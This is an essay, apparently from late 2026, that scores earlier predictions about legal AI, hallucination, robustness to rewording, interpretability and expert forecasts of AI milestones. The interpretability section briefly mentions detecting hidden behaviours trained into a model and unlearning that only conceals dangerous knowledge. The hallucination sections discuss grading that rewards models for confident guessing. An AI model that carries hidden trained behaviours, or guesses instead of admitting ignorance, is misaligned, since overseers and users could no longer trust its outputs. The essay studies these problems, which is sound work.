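Citing law that does not exist is the best-known failure of legal AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had not checked that the cases were real. Early studies suggest that such errors were common. Posner and Saran cite a 2024 study in which general-purpose models gave false information in response to 58% to 88% of legal queries. Karp and colleagues cite another study, which found rates of 17% to 33% for commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering. The two studies are not directly comparable, and both predate the current models.

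A legal case invented by a language model looks exactly like a real one until someone looks it up. Remus and Levy suggested judging legal software by proportionality, meaning whether its work is good enough for the task given how little it costs. By that standard, an occasional error may be tolerable in a letter contesting a parking ticket but not in a court filing, where a lawyer has to verify every citation anyway. Checking also reduces the hours that the software saves.

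### The verdict on tasks

Remus and Levy's statement that it was impossible to model the use of precedent was true of the systems of 2017, which it described, but it no longer holds. Models now apply a precedent they are given, and they apply rules to hypothetical facts well enough that law professors prefer their short answers to those of colleagues.

Their broader point, that legal writing takes a creativity and flexibility that computers did not show at the time, no longer holds for short pieces of analysis. It has held for a finished brief that a lawyer could file without checking, but the only test of a long document here used models from 2025. I don't expect it to hold much longer.

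The distinction between drafting and legal writing matters much less now, because it depended on how the software of the time worked. A template can produce a will but is useless for a brief. A language model produces both in the same way, without anyone first having to turn the lawyer's thinking into instructions. The distinction may still be a decent guide to how much checking the output needs.

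They also said that unscripted human interaction was too complex for any set of instructions "at least at the present time". The Turing test results showed that this no longer holds for typed conversation. It is much less clear whether it still holds for interviewing a frightened defendant or reading a witness's face. Some of their reasons for keeping human advisers did not concern ability. A client may want a lawyer's advice because having followed it can serve as a defence in court, or so that someone else shares the blame for a bad decision.

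The Susskinds' predictions have held up rather well. Machines now perform many tasks that professionals used to do, often for people with no training. Remus and Levy were more careful about the technology of 2017, but the Susskinds better predicted how it would develop.

### The verdict on jobs

The 13% estimate cannot be scored, because Remus and Levy assumed that the amount of legal work would stay the same, and nobody can observe how many hours lawyers would have billed if it had. They knew that the assumption was unrealistic in the long run. Cash machines, for example, made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and for a time the number of tellers per person rose, though it had been expected to fall. By many estimates, more than three-quarters of Americans' civil legal needs go unmet. If software makes lawyers cheaper, some people with those needs may hire one.

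Remus and Levy concluded that technology was displacing lawyers "at a modest pace." The American Bar Association counted about 1.3 million lawyers in the United States in both 2017 and 2024, so the claim has held by that measure. The measure is crude, because a lawyer who has lost half of his or her clients still counts as a lawyer. Most of the models in the experiments described above also came out after 2024, and law firms are slow to adopt new tools, so the 2024 count may not reflect the models' effects. If software did make lawyers 2.5% more productive each year, as Remus and Levy supposed, and the same number of lawyers worked the same hours, then demand for legal work would have grown about as fast.

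A fall in the number of lawyers would not prove much by itself either. In 2009, long before this software existed, the 250 largest American firms laid off 5,259 lawyers, about 4% of the total. Remus and Levy blamed the weak market of those years mainly on an oversupply of lawyers. Any estimate of AI's effect on employment will have to separate it from the effect of the business cycle.

The opposing forecasts about jobs have not come true. Lawyers still have a monopoly on representing other people in court, although anyone can now ask a chatbot for the kind of legal advice that used to require an appointment. McGinnis and Pearce's forecast cannot be scored as Remus and Levy quote it, because it has no date. Lippe and Katz's cannot be scored either, because they could always say that AI has not yet fully enhanced the services they had in mind.

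A claim about lawyers and machines can also become impossible to score because of how it defines legal practice. A contract lawyer who reviewed documents for a large firm sued for overtime pay, which American law denies to professionals. In 2015 an appeals court accepted that he might not have been practising law, because he had provided only "services that a machine could have provided". Under that definition, no machine can ever practise law, since any task it learns to do will stop counting as legal practice. Remus and Levy objected to the court's reasoning because a machine may do the same task differently and make different mistakes.

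## Claims about errors, trust and explanation

The claims scored so far were mostly about tasks that language software could not do. In the same years, researchers also warned that it would state falsehoods fluently, change its answers when the wording changed, fail in ways that were hard to foresee, and make choices that nobody could explain. People who think the sceptics got something right usually have these warnings in mind. Marcus's doubts about trust and transparency did hold, but some of the warnings have held up much better than others.

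### Fluent mistakes in translation

Some of the clearest early examples came from machine translation. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained separate German-to-English systems on five kinds of text and tested each on sentences from the other four. Given the film subtitle *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), a neural system trained on software texts wrote "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls".

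An older kind of system, which assembles translations from a stored table of phrases, also failed on this sentence after training on medical texts. It wrote "Schaue by dich around", which any reader can see is useless. The neural translations look fine, and Koehn and Knowles worried that "hallucinated content" would mislead people who only wanted the gist. Rare words caused the same trouble. One German sentence said that the police closed in on a man, using the verb *einkesselte*, which did not appear in the training text. The older system left the verb in German, while the neural one wrote that the police "stabbed him".

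A year later, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that a simple search could find translations "completely untethered from the source material". To detect them, they translated a sentence twice, the second time after slightly altering it, and scored both versions by their overlap with a human translation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) applied this method with a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a hallucination when the first version scored at least 20 and the second no more than 3. During hallucinations, the network kept producing text but largely ignored the source sentence.

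Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, traced hallucinations partly to rare training examples and partly to faulty training data. By 2023 they had become uncommon in translation. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes them as hard to find in clean text, though misspellings or odd capitals in the source could still cause them. Hofstadter's mock Swedish, a far bigger disturbance, still produced confident English in 2022. The warning about translation is therefore out of date for ordinary text but has held for strange text. Invented output remained much more common in summaries and answers to questions than in translation.

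### How a model comes to invent a birthday

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best available account of what causes hallucinations in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation starts with the base model, the network as it stands after learning to predict text and before developers train it to follow instructions. Suppose its training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday comes up only once. Take one of the 1,000 at random and hide it. There is a 20% chance that nothing in the other 999 gives the date. New text from the same sources will therefore be about someone whose birthday the network has never seen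 roughly 20% of the time. (This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.)

A network that imitates its training text well will write statements about such people as often as the text does, and in the same confident form. For each one it has to choose among 365 dates with nothing to go on, so its rate of false birthdays is about

$$0.20 \times \tfrac{364}{365} \approx 0.199.$$

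Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections, no algorithm can beat this figure if the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the text. The proof compares writing with judging. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge of truth by calling a statement true when the model gives it a high enough probability. If the judge often errs, the writer must err too, by roughly

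$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in judging}.$$

A judge that cannot tell a real birthday from a false one is wrong up to half the time, which puts the writer's error rate close to 100%. This doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time or on the Transformer, and it would happen even if the training text contained no mistakes.

Some invented answers have a different cause. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems at length, spelled the word out and counted one. A better model can avoid errors like this, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

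The base model's errors are not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They argue that models still confidently make up many answers after further training because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than the zero for "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

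Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ with each question and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. If a model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. (The paper prints two, but its own formula gives three.) A model that is 50% sure would expect to lose a point by answering, and should say that it doesn't know.

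### Hallucination rates in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests what models remember about subjects such as law, health and software, and penalizes wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis, the company behind it, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. This rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of declining to answer, and is much higher than the share of all its answers that are false.

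In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed the lowest rates as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's two newest models. Astra got more questions right than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so knowing more evidently doesn't ensure that a model declines to answer when it doesn't know.

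The published figures allow a test of the argument about grading on real models. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22% of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, which together with its 11% hallucination rate implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which of the two ranks higher depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized.

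| Cost of a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 | 68 |
| 1 point | 54 | 46 |
| 3 points | 45 | 2 |

A developer who trains for the measure in the first row will prefer the model that states four times as many falsehoods. Restraint can also reduce the number of correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate of falsehoods but is not among the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right.

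The benchmark dates from 2025, so it cannot measure the fall since 2019. GPT-2 got few factual questions right that year and had not been trained to say that it didn't know, so nearly all its other answers were presumably false. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning that they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the best score was 54, even though the company had removed the questions that had become too easy.

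Search should help most with rare facts, because a page that states the birthday makes up for the missing memory. There is less evidence on how much it helps. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that the best models got facts wrong about a third of the time and that search tools helped, but the article is an AI-written summary and may contain errors. Legal research tools that search a database before answering still gave false information in the older tests. Kalai and colleagues' argument also applies to models that search, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

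An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, and a newer model can do this more often even if it is more reliable in other ways. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to omit key facts.

The claim that language models state falsehoods fluently has held up. A claim that they *must* do so would be hard to defend, because the rate of such falsehoods now ranges from 4% to well over half among models released within months of each other. Much of the difference probably comes from what developers choose to reward.

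### The same question in other words

In the late 2010s, small changes to the input could sharply reduce a system's performance. For example, adding one sentence to each paragraph halved the scores of reading comprehension systems.

The best recent measurement is Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variations in the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and the related questions, those five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra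 did best, at 92.4%, while the weakest of the smaller, faster models highlighted in the paper scored 18.6%.

Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, gets four questions in a row right only

$$0.97^4 \approx 0.885$$

of the time. The strict score therefore mixes ordinary slips with sensitivity to the changes, and can't show how much the wording matters by itself. Images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the best models' trouble with reworded text must be fairly small. The test also overstates how often models fail in everyday use, since each original question had to defeat at least one of five earlier models at least once in four attempts.

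Longer instructions can still make a model's answers much worse, as the car wash experiments with commercial prompts showed. Benchmark developers also still test for the problem. One of Artificial Analysis's indexes includes a test of whether a model's decision stays consistent when someone rewords the options, moves them or negates the question.

The claim that answers change with the wording still holds, but the effect is much weaker. It once halved scores, and now lowers the best models' scores by a few points on easy text and by more on pictures or in cluttered prompts.

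The way Kelly and colleagues found their questions is good evidence that failures are hard to predict. They started from popular social media posts showing elementary mistakes by newly released models, and kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. Users were still finding these failures after release, so developers had evidently not caught them all. Researchers can now roughly predict where errors will occur, for example on rare facts and in pictures, but the warning has held in the sense that nobody can reliably predict which easy question a given model will get wrong next.

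### Explaining what happens inside

Koehn and Knowles listed a seventh challenge that they did not test. They wrote that neural systems were "much less interpretable" than older ones, because the reasons for choosing a word lay "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values". Recent work has weakened this claim more than any other in this section.

Between its attention steps, a Transformer passes the vector $x$ at each position through a layer of neurons. Neuron $i$ computes a single number $a_i$ from the vector and then adds that multiple of its own fixed vector $w_i$:

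$$x' = x + \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i.$$

If each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, researchers could tell what the network was adding at each step. For years, neurons did not seem to work this way. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and many researchers turned to training a second network to separate the concepts in the first.

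Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had shared that view. In 2023 a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, by its most generous measure. In October 2026 Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to respond to a jumble of things made sense in light of how they had developed. One began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and tools, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

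We have good reason to distrust explanations that merely sound right. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods produce convincing explanations even of untrained networks. They compare this to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity with the standard analysis.

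Goodfire's follow-up meets this objection better than most work in the field, because it uses descriptions of neurons to make predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. From the description alone, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. The comparison was with random text, which made the task easier, since a random passage is unlikely to be about whatever the neuron detects, such as Colorado. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace it with a simulation based on its description. Switching a neuron off makes the network's predictions worse, and for strong responses the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

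Anthropic's researchers reached a similar result by looking at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in text about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, though the passages have little else in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

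These results already have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to find hidden behaviours trained into a model in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They also used neurons to show that most methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

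Knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to explain an answer. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, about 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer matter for each word, and there are many layers, so an explanation of one word could involve thousands of small contributions. The problem may get worse as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each word but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders can't check whether the findings apply to the leading companies' unpublished designs, though they may well apply.

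The claim that nobody could interpret a network's parts is now largely out of date, at least for open models. The claim that nobody can fully explain why a model gave a particular answer still holds, but this limit looks temporary, because researchers can now name some of a network's parts and test whether the names are accurate.

### More errors than whom?

Every system and every person makes errors, so the claim that a system makes them can hardly fail. The claim that it makes more errors than a competent person doing the same task could turn out false, and whether it holds depends on the task. Law professors who compared answers to students' questions flagged the models' answers as harmful much less often than their colleagues' answers. On whole pieces of office work, Hong found that even the two models that top Epoch AI's own index of capabilities fell short of an employee. Most people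 can count the mugs without steam, but a bored person might also make a mistake in a long run of such questions.

The best models almost certainly know more of the answers in AA-Omniscience than any one specialist, who would know only one or two of its subjects. A sensible specialist would leave questions on the other subjects blank. Fable 5.1 left few questions blank. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time.

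This difference matters for trust because it affects how much a reader has to check. Suppose one assistant makes ten mistakes in a hundred statements and marks exactly those ten as doubtful, while another makes two and marks none. The second is more accurate, but someone who needs every statement to be right has to check ten statements from the first and all hundred from the second. Koehn and Knowles had noticed the same thing in 2017, in a case where the worse-looking translation was safer because its failure was visible.

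In its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. A law firm partner would probably be similarly strict about an invented citation in a junior lawyer's work.

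## Dated forecasts by researchers and by optimists

Few of the critics quoted so far gave a year, and phrases like "a fairly distant prospect" and "extremely far away" can't be checked against a date. In 2016, though, several hundred AI researchers gave years and probabilities in a survey by Katja Grace of the forecasting project AI Impacts and four colleagues. Most of these researchers had never published an essay on the limits of machines, so their answers partly make up for a sample that consists mainly of famous quotations.

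### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The team compared them with a sample of those who had not replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations and country.

The survey listed 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-seller, and each researcher considered four chosen at random. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could, if it chose, reach it in less than a year. Half the researchers named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that a milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the raw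 medians for both halves.

| Milestone | Median year for an even chance | Median chance by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent person with no training in translation | 2023 | 50% |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | 25% |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 50% |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2046 | 1% |
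| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | 5% |
| Routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, and think of the theorems too | 2066 | 5% |

The published paper has slightly different dates, because Grace and colleagues combined the two halves. They fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's three answers, giving that person's probability that the milestone is feasible by year $t$, and averaged the curves:

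$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

The combined forecast is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches one half. That year is 2024 for translation, 2026 for the essay and 2049 for the novel.

### Two gradings from 2023

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Going by the median dates, he judged that the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Their date for the essay milestone was exactly right, while AI reached the Python milestone in 2021, five years before the median date. Only one result fell outside their 90% range: they had been 90% sure that software would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

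A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities reached a similar verdict that February, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). The post uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ that a forecaster gave and what happened, $o_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A perfect Brier score is 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The 2016 median forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had placed every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had placed them 1.5 times closer.

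The two graders disagreed about the essay. The Rethink Priorities post rated it not yet feasible because there was no clear case of high marks. A reader then asked ChatGPT the survey's example question, about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave the answer 5 out of 9. The post's author later thought that GPT-4, released in March 2023, met the standard.

### The milestones in December 2026

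**Translation.** AI has reached this milestone. The WMT rankings suggest that machines passed commissioned translators in the major languages around 2024, so they presumably passed fluent amateurs somewhat earlier, close to the forecast date of 2023.

AI can now also write the history essay, and the survey's median date for this was about right. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, noted in 2023 that GPT-4 did fairly well even in college classes. By 2026 ChatGPT was outscoring the best human candidates on the University of Tokyo's humanities exam. The survey also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied text. Newly written text passes such software easily.

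Alexander reckons that simple Python sorting programs stopped being a challenge for AI in 2021. METR's tests now include software tasks that take a skilled person more than eight hours.

The forecast for the Putnam mathematics competition was about 25 years too late. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best student scored 90, but those problems had been public for months. The December 2025 competition was a cleaner test because its problems were new. The start-up Axiom Math announced machine-checked proofs for all twelve, though some took longer than the students were allowed.

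**Publishable theorems.** OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 would be publishable in any journal, and hundreds of other manuscripts came with it. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, counts solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had tried about 4,000, according to Mowshowitz, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. No mathematician has that success rate on open problems, so "routinely" seems fair. The evidence is weakest for the milestone's last clause, because people supplied the problems. But a lab that can do this could surely have a model propose theorems within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires. AI reached the milestone 40 years before the median date.

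The effect on mathematicians was already large that autumn. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs about their job prospects and the long-term health of the field.

The best-seller milestone remains open and is the hardest to judge, because readers buy novels partly for the name on the cover. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages in the styles of well-known authors. Expert readers disliked what ordinary chatbots wrote, but they preferred the output of models tuned on an author's complete works to passages by expert human writers. The passages were a few hundred words long, far shorter than a novel.

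The evidence for the other language milestones is mixed. Alexander judged that AI had reached the three about answering questions in 2022. That looks right for questions without a definite answer, since law professors prefer models' short answers to their colleagues'. For factual questions, the standard was to beat an expert who has internet access, and neither grader cited a direct comparison. Alexander also counted the milestone of explaining a program's moves in a game as reached. That milestone requires only an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", so a plausible explanation is enough even if it isn't the real reason for the move.

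The forecasts about speech are less settled. Alexander counted transcription in noisy rooms as done by 2022, but faulty transcripts probably still caused trouble in the 2025 translation contest. Listeners in *Human or Machine?* could still usually tell machine speech from human speech, though they heard dialogues and the survey asked about reading aloud. The experience of the payments company Klarna suggests caution about phone banking. It replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant in 2024, and a year later its chief executive told Bloomberg that quality had suffered and that the company was hiring people again.

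Two of the survey's milestones involved learning to translate an unfamiliar language. One was to match a team of experts working from a single translated document, and the median date for that was 2036. The closest result, though it falls short, is in Google's report on Gemini 1.5 (2024). Given a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences, the model translated Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The other milestone was to learn a language from subtitled films, which nobody seems to have tried.

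The chances that half of the researchers gave for "within 10 years" came due in June 2026, so it is now possible to score them too. For the six milestones in the table, the chances add up to

$$0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.36,$$

which means that these researchers expected AI to reach one or two of the six. It reached five, if the October proofs show that the theorem milestone was already feasible in June. The Brier score is 0.48, almost twice as bad as answering 50% every time. This is harsher than a fair grade for the whole survey. Language and mathematics were the areas where AI moved fastest, while Planned Obsolescence notes that games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers expected. It still shows how much the good grades of 2023 depended on when the graders looked.

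### The second round, in 2022

Grace ran the survey again in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and a response rate of 17%. This time the forecasts did badly within months. Alexander found that nine milestones had come before the median forecast date and none after. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% range, meaning the researchers had given them less than a one in ten chance of arriving so soon.

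AI had reached some of the nine milestones before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected a machine to play that well by 2027. Software had been writing simple Python and grouping unfamiliar images since 2021, but the median forecast for both was 2025. Grace had kept these items so that the questions would match those in the 2016 survey.

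ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges Alexander relied on ruled that it met five further milestones. The researchers had put those four to ten years away. Alexander used these five to test the objection that the earlier ones were trick questions, since respondents may have assumed that any milestone on the list still lay ahead. For these five that assumption was correct, so it doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong.

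Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did. They again expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first. The count of nine may be slightly low, because Alexander's table for 2016 counts transcription and filming a scene from a new angle as done, while the table for 2022 leaves both open. Including them would make it eleven.

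Professional forecasters didn't do better on language models in those years. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about politics and economics. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022 on MATH, a benchmark of high-school contest problems. Their forecast was more optimistic than Steinhardt's, but the best model scored 50%.

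### Nearly the same question, 77 years apart

The best-known result of the 2016 survey, the date for human-level AI, is probably its least useful. Grace and colleagues asked most participants when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answer was an even chance within 45 years, or by 2061. They asked the rest when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the combined answer was an even chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

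An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts found an even larger gap among those who gave probabilities for a fixed year. For 20 years ahead, the median probability they gave was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. People who answered about all occupations had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of obstacles that they would overlook when asked about "every task". Some respondents may also have considered what employers would adopt rather than what machines could do, despite instructions not to.

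Forecasts also depended on whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. Those asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing chose one 40 years away. Those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%, when consistent answers would have matched. For AI producing a song good enough for the US Top 40, the first group gave a 50% chance within ten years and the second gave 27.5%. Nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts, so the team weights them equally.

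AI Impacts has kept all these variants in later rounds to measure the effect, as Grace explains in the organisation's *FAQ*, and the effect has persisted. In the 2023 round, 2,778 respondents gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Respondents who named a year put an even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

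Most of these respondents work on particular problems in vision, robotics or statistics, and had probably never thought much about when human-level AI would arrive. People in that position make up an answer on the spot, and the wording of the question can easily change it.

### Always about as far away

According to Platt's law, a joke in the field, human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Alexander suspects that the milestone forecasts partly work the same way. Suppose a researcher says "six years" to mean "hard, but people are making progress". That researcher will say 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. If the milestone is reached in 2023, the first answer will look brilliant and the second foolish, though neither involved much foresight.

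Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical median forecast across the 32 milestones moved three years later. That is halfway between the zero years expected if researchers had a particular date in mind and learned nothing new, and the six expected if they had a fixed number of years from the present in mind. The forecast for translation moved from 2023 to 2027. The forecast for the history essay moved from 2023 to 2025, even though AI was about to reach that milestone at the time of the second survey.

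Researchers did revise their forecasts for the hardest milestones. The median date fell from 2066 to 2037 for publishable theorems, from 2051 to 2027 for the Putnam, and from 2046 to 2032 for the best-seller. The revised Putnam date was a good forecast, about a year too late. The revised theorem date was still off by about a decade.

The headline forecast for human-level AI shifted only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the year after ChatGPT's release.

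The 2023 round also has the clearest miss on mathematics. The researchers expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Some mathematicians dispute how much credit OpenAI deserves, but either way the solution came three years after the forecast, 24 years earlier than predicted.

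Even in late 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which answers forecasting questions every month, gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, but AI did so within a year of the report.

In 2023, researchers also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Jobs in computing or mathematics were the most common answer, with 91 mentions, ahead of science and health care. AI has since advanced most in computing and mathematics. That doesn't mean those jobs will be automated soon, but the respondents were judging their own line of work, which they should have known best.

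AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The monthly panel has since covered many of the same topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in June 2026, the panel returned to its question about AI's impact on society by 2040 and asked for forecasts of METR's time horizons.

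### The optimists

Optimists also made many confident claims from 2015 to 2019. It is fair to score these as the critics' claims were scored, by their exact wording and any date they contain.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told *The Guardian* in May 2015 that computers would develop common sense within a decade, and that people might treat them as friends not long after. He reasoned that networks were learning to turn whole sentences into what he called thought vectors, which would let a machine follow a chain of reasoning by moving from one thought to the next.

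The decade in Hinton's forecast ended in May 2025. The best models scored above SimpleBench's small human sample only in 2026, so by that measure he was about a year late. By the stricter standard of *reliable* common sense, Marcus and Davis's claim has held up and Hinton's forecast has not yet come true. It would be inconsistent to judge both claims correct on the same evidence. Hinton was right that machines would pick up everyday knowledge by learning vectors from text, but representing a sentence as a single vector was a dead end. That was the same bottleneck that made recurrent translation systems lose information about the early words of a long sentence.

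Hinton's other well-known forecast, made in 2016, was about software that reads medical images. He said that people should stop training radiologists because the software would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025).

Technology companies were just as confident about chatbots. In spring 2016, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "bots are the new apps", and Facebook opened Messenger to bots that would let people order flowers or follow the news by chatting. A week before Nadella's remark, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after users taught it to post racist messages.

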